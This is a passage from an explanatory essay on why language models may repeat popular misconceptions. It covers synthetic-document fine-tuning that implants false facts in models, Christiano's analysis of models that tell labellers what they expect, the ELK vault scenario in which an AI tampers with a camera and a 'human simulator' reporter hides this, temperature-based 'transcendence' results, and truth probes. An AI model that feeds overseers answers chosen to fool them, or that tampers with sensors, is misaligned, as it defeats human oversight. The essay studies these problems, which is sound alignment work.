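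The documents also placed each falsehood in a detailed account of a world where it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. The researchers had to decide, for example, whether an inverse cube law would change the length of the year. In effect, they supplied in advance the supporting lies that Yudkowsky's liar had to invent one by one. Documents that agreed with one another and stated the false claim directly worked best, and a wider variety of documents made the model apply the claim more broadly. A lie that conflicts with many truths may therefore take little extra information to encode if enough text already explains the contradictions away, as the literature around a conspiracy theory often tries to do.

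The apparent authority of the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in them with famous ones, invented ones or none, and the model accepted the facts about equally. Rewriting the technical language in lay terms weakened belief somewhat on some tests. These small effects seem to conflict with the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues reported. However, the biographies in Li's study contradicted one another within the same training run, so style could help the model decide between them, whereas all the implanted documents for a fact agreed.

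Longer reasoning didn't help the model recover the truth either. The researchers taught Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, along with five other falsehoods. They then had it reason for longer and longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Its belief in the falsehoods barely changed. In one case the model wrote that 350°F is the common advice but still answered 450°F.

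These experiments used models that had finished their ordinary training. The false documents made up half of the new text, and nothing in the other half argued against them. The number of documents per fact was similar to the number in Dolma that link vaccines to autism, but Dolma contains even more documents that reject the link. When a model trains on a real corpus, corrections counteract a falsehood from the start. This effect is weaker for plausible falsehoods that few texts contradict, which were also the ones that Slocum and colleagues found easiest to implant and hardest to tell apart from knowledge.

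## Why a model that contains the truth may still state the error

The model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity could still identify the law as an error when the researchers asked it to find one. A model can therefore write something different from what it represents. Log loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the next token.

Suppose the writer of a blog post about the brain has written "scientists agree that we use only" and is about to add "ten percent". A model that gives this ending a probability of 0.9 needs about 3.2 fewer bits to encode it than a model that gives it 0.1, even if both represent the brain equally well. Compressing a mistaken writer's text well requires predicting the mistake, so the saving here comes from representing what such writers believe.

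### Honest answers and predicted answers

In 2021 Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, analysed this problem for a model trained to answer questions. In his example, the model receives several days of video and has to predict what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People supply the answers it trains on.

Christiano compared two models that could do well at this. The intended model predicts what will happen and translates that prediction into words. The instrumental model also predicts what will happen, but then gives the answer it predicts the people who label the data would give. If someone is going to blackmail Alice in a way the labellers would miss, both models represent the blackmail, but only the intended model's answer includes it.

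Training might favour the instrumental model because it is shorter. Christiano supposed that both models contain the same world model, which takes about a trillion bits and already includes people and the way they talk. The instrumental model only needs a read-out that points to the labellers' answers, which might take 1,000 bits. The intended model needs its own rules for turning the world model's contents into English. Word meanings contain a lot of detail that doesn't compress, so this read-out might take 10,000 bits. The figures are illustrative, but with any similar ones, a preference for short descriptions would select the instrumental model, which predicts what people say.

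The instrumental model also fits the data better wherever the labellers are wrong. Suppose they get 1% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the instrumental model can predict which ones. The intended model then needs about 0.08 extra bits per label. Even if its read-out were 9,000 bits shorter than the instrumental model's, instead of 9,000 bits longer, it would lose that advantage after about 111,000 labels, and more answers from the same people would put it further behind.

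Christiano proposed offsetting the bits needed to specify the honest read-out by using it to shorten the description of people. This can work because rules for what words mean also contain information about how people use them. His scheme specifies the model in two stages. The first contains both read-outs and half of the world model, but no facts about how people answer questions. The second fills in the rest, keeping only versions in which the two read-outs agree on the training questions. If just one version in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ has people using language correctly, the agreement requirement saves 10,000 bits.

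| Model | World model (bits) | Read-outs (bits) | Saved by agreement (bits) | Total (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | N | 1,000 | 0 | N + 1,000 |
| Intended | N | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Both read-outs, required to agree | N | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

At best, this puts the honest read-out level with its rival. To give the honest read-out an advantage, Christiano suggested adding questions on which a more careful process, using extra cameras, more people and other AI systems, had corrected the labellers. The corrected answers no longer fit a model that predicts the ordinary labellers. They would fit one that predicts the careful process, but that model might need a 2,000-bit read-out, which would make it 1,000 bits longer than the honest model after counting the honest model's savings. This result depends on several further assumptions, and Christiano called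 the whole set somewhat heroic.

Christiano also doubted how much the scheme could save, because training could make the two read-outs agree by turning one into a copy of the other. He thought the specifics were fairly unlikely to hold up, and he didn't know whether the problem was central to AI alignment or a minor special case. One commenter objected that any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of honest answering, but that it clearly differs from imitating people because people can be mistaken or manipulated.

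He also argued that wrong labels do harm only when the model can recognise the mistake. If neither the labeller nor the model can see a chair hidden behind another object, the wrong count does not teach the model to imitate people. Labels that repeat popular misconceptions do cause this harm, because a model can learn from its corpus which questions labellers will get wrong.

Christiano was writing about training models to answer questions. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model learns only to predict what people write, and a separate mechanism for honestly reporting what the model represents as true would take extra bits without necessarily saving any. The nearest substitute is to predict what a careful writer would say, which the model must do anyway for text by careful writers. This gives true answers only where those writers are right.

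### The human simulator

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) extended the problem to questions whose answers people can't check. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose footage looks good to people. But the footage would also look good if the system had tampered with the camera or replaced the diamond with a fake.

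To predict the footage correctly, the system has to represent the tampering. People would therefore like to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system represents. They can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answers, but two reporters would do equally well there. The direct translator converts the system's representation of the vault into human terms. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The two disagree only when the person would be fooled. If the training answers contain a human mistake, the human simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistake.

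One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which a human simulator uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. When the original human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this modified version is too.

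These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works however the system represents the world, so they rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure. Their examples don't show that training usually produces a human simulator. Popular misconceptions are also an easier problem than the vault, since somebody usually knows the right answer and can add it to the training data.

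### When the most likely answer is true

A model that predicts what people write can still answer truthfully, depending on how it chooses from the answers it predicts. Suppose 40% of writers answer a question correctly, and the model has learned the frequencies exactly. If the model always picks the most probable answer, it will be right when the other 60% are spread over ten different errors at 6% each, but wrong when they all share one misconception.

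Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer with its predicted probability. At a lower temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the most probable answer even more likely. The table shows how often the model gives the true answer.

| Temperature | Ten errors at 6% each | One misconception at 60% |
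| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model gives the true answer equally often in both cases. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors, but it also removes the truth if a single misconception is more common. Code length doesn't show when this will happen. An answer takes an average of 2.96 bits to encode in the first case and only 0.97 in the second, so the model predicts writers better where its most likely answer is false.

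Variation in wording can also favor the error. Suppose 45% of writers give the true answer, in three wordings at 15% each, while 30% repeat a misconception in the same words. The truth is more common, but the most probable single answer is false. This effect favors popular sayings over careful explanations, which people tend to phrase in their own way.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

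In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested low temperature on networks that had learned chess by imitation. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on online games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks saw only the moves and results, not the ratings or a picture of the board. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks both played at a rating of around 1500. The third did not surpass the players it learned from.

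The researchers also proved that, in a simplified setting, low temperature is necessary for such gains. If every expert is equally likely to answer every question, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 does as well as the experts do on average, so it can't beat the best one. At a low enough temperature, it can beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would. Lowering the temperature works for one expert who makes random mistakes, and for several experts who are each right about a different subject and guess about the rest.

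Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. It chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonable moves and then make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

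Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third network failed to improve because its data were less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves varied less as the rating cap rose. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, while players rated 1500 may share more of their weaknesses. Lower temperatures also helped language models on a test of reading comprehension, but the models were given the relevant passage, so the result is only weak evidence about misconceptions. The researchers caution that they have shown only that errors can be removed, not that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

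In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to written facts. They invented a network of people, places and other entities, and had simulated experts write about it. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and got the others wrong at random, a model trained on the writing of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

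They acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote would preserve. A model can still do better than its sources if people write more about the subjects they know. Suppose 10 specialists and 90 other people write about a topic. All the specialists are right, but only 18 of the others are, so 72% of the group hold the misconception. If each specialist writes 20 statements and everyone else writes one, 218 of the 290 statements are true, so the most probable answer is true.

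In a test of this effect, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts but tended to write about familiar subjects. Models trained on enough of these experts reached nearly perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose as experts kept more strictly to what they knew. However, the procedure appears to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so no single false answer was common. The experiment therefore supports the value of expertise but did not test it against a real shared misconception. People who know better also sometimes write very little about a misconception, as with magnet therapy for arthritis.

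Abreu and colleagues also tested models on questions that no single expert could answer, because the answer combined facts known to different experts. A billion-parameter model got 34% of these right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A simple guessing strategy got 20%. Abreu and colleagues attribute the model's correct answers to a bias towards simple solutions, since combining known facts is simpler than memorising every combination. This is closer than majority voting to the effect the compression argument depends on, but all the facts in this test were correct.

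### True or commonly believed?

If a model represents the truth separately from what it predicts people will write, researchers might be able to read the answer from its internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns that point to the truth even when the output is false. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) applies this idea to choosing answers, scoring the candidates using the average difference in a model's internal activity across 50 labelled examples. It also cites earlier work by Burns and colleagues, who found a truth signal without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. That signal could indicate the right answer even when the model generated a wrong one.

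For popular misconceptions, it matters whether such a signal tracks truth or common belief. The two are easy to confuse, as these examples show.

| Statement | Signal for truth | Signal for common belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is the capital of France | High | High |
| The Renaissance began in Japan | Low | Low |
| Humans use only ten percent of their brains | Low | High |
| A day on Mercury is longer than its year | High | Low |

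Only the last two rows separate the signals, but most of the evidence comes from statements like those in the first two. Ravfogel and colleagues even describe the truth that language models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in their training data.

The historical role-play experiment gives some evidence that the signal tracks more than who would agree with a statement. Sturgeon and colleagues compared falsehoods that a historical figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The direction in the model's activity that separated the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. After Llama was fine-tuned to play the figures, its average score was 0.43 for the falsehoods they believed and 0.86 for truths they accepted. So the model represented whether the figure would say something separately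 from whether it was true. But modern text overwhelmingly rejects ideas such as the luminiferous aether, so a signal for what most modern writers accept would give similar results.

Other tests leave out the misconceptions that the model itself repeats, which are the cases that would settle the question. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's default belief while it plays a character who denies the facts. The researchers asked the model each question five times without the character and discarded the questions it usually got wrong, which makes sense for detecting lies.

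*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes may detect what the model believes, which can differ from the truth. This belief signal predicts whether the model will retract a wrong answer. If the model has absorbed a misconception, the same signal could make it less likely to retract the error. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe trained on factual labels may reflect those labels rather than the model's knowledge, and that a simple true-or-false probe has no category for statements the model knows nothing about.

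Truth directions aren't always dependable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that these directions work mainly for recalled facts and fail when judging a statement requires intermediate calculations. The compression argument is strongest for truths that follow from a general theory, and judging those truths often requires such calculations.

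Later training can also change what the probes detect. Most of the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted looked like genuine knowledge on standard truth probes, though not on stricter ones. A standard probe can therefore give a high score to a falsehood that enough training documents support. Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which OLMo's checkpoints switched back and forth between "is true" and "sounds true", remains the closest thing to a direct test.

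### What training for accuracy can draw on

Post-training could teach a model new facts, or it could teach the model to use facts it already has. The number of bits involved suggests that much of the effect comes from existing knowledge. If people compare 10,000 pairs of answers and mark the better one in each, their marks provide at most one bit per pair, or 10,000 bits in total. If replacing a myth with an unrelated fact takes 100 bits, the marks could teach at most 100 such corrections from scratch. A general instruction to answer like a careful writer might take only a few hundred bits, and it could correct thousands of answers at once if the model had already learned the corrections in pretraining.

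This explanation fits Laubrock's results on negation, where the base models already represented the correct answers internally and post-training got them to state those answers. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work that made models more truthful by adjusting their internal activity along a truth direction. This adjustment adds no information about individual facts.

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that language models were less gullible than people about myths such as the belief that people are either left-brained or right-brained. We would expect this if models can use the debunkings in their training text. But the myths came from a well-known book that debunks them, so the test doesn't show that models can identify a false belief that nobody has corrected.

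Further training can change what a model represents as true, as well as what it says. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough method of training Llama to take on historical characters. After this training, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, and those truths scored lower on a truth probe trained on the altered model.

Christiano's problem also returns at this stage, because people decide which answers count as accurate. If most of them believe that magnets help arthritis, the model scores better by agreeing, even if its training text contains good evidence against the claim. Looking up the answers before marking them would help in this case, because someone has tested the treatment, but it would not have helped with the number of human chromosomes in 1950, when the textbooks were wrong.
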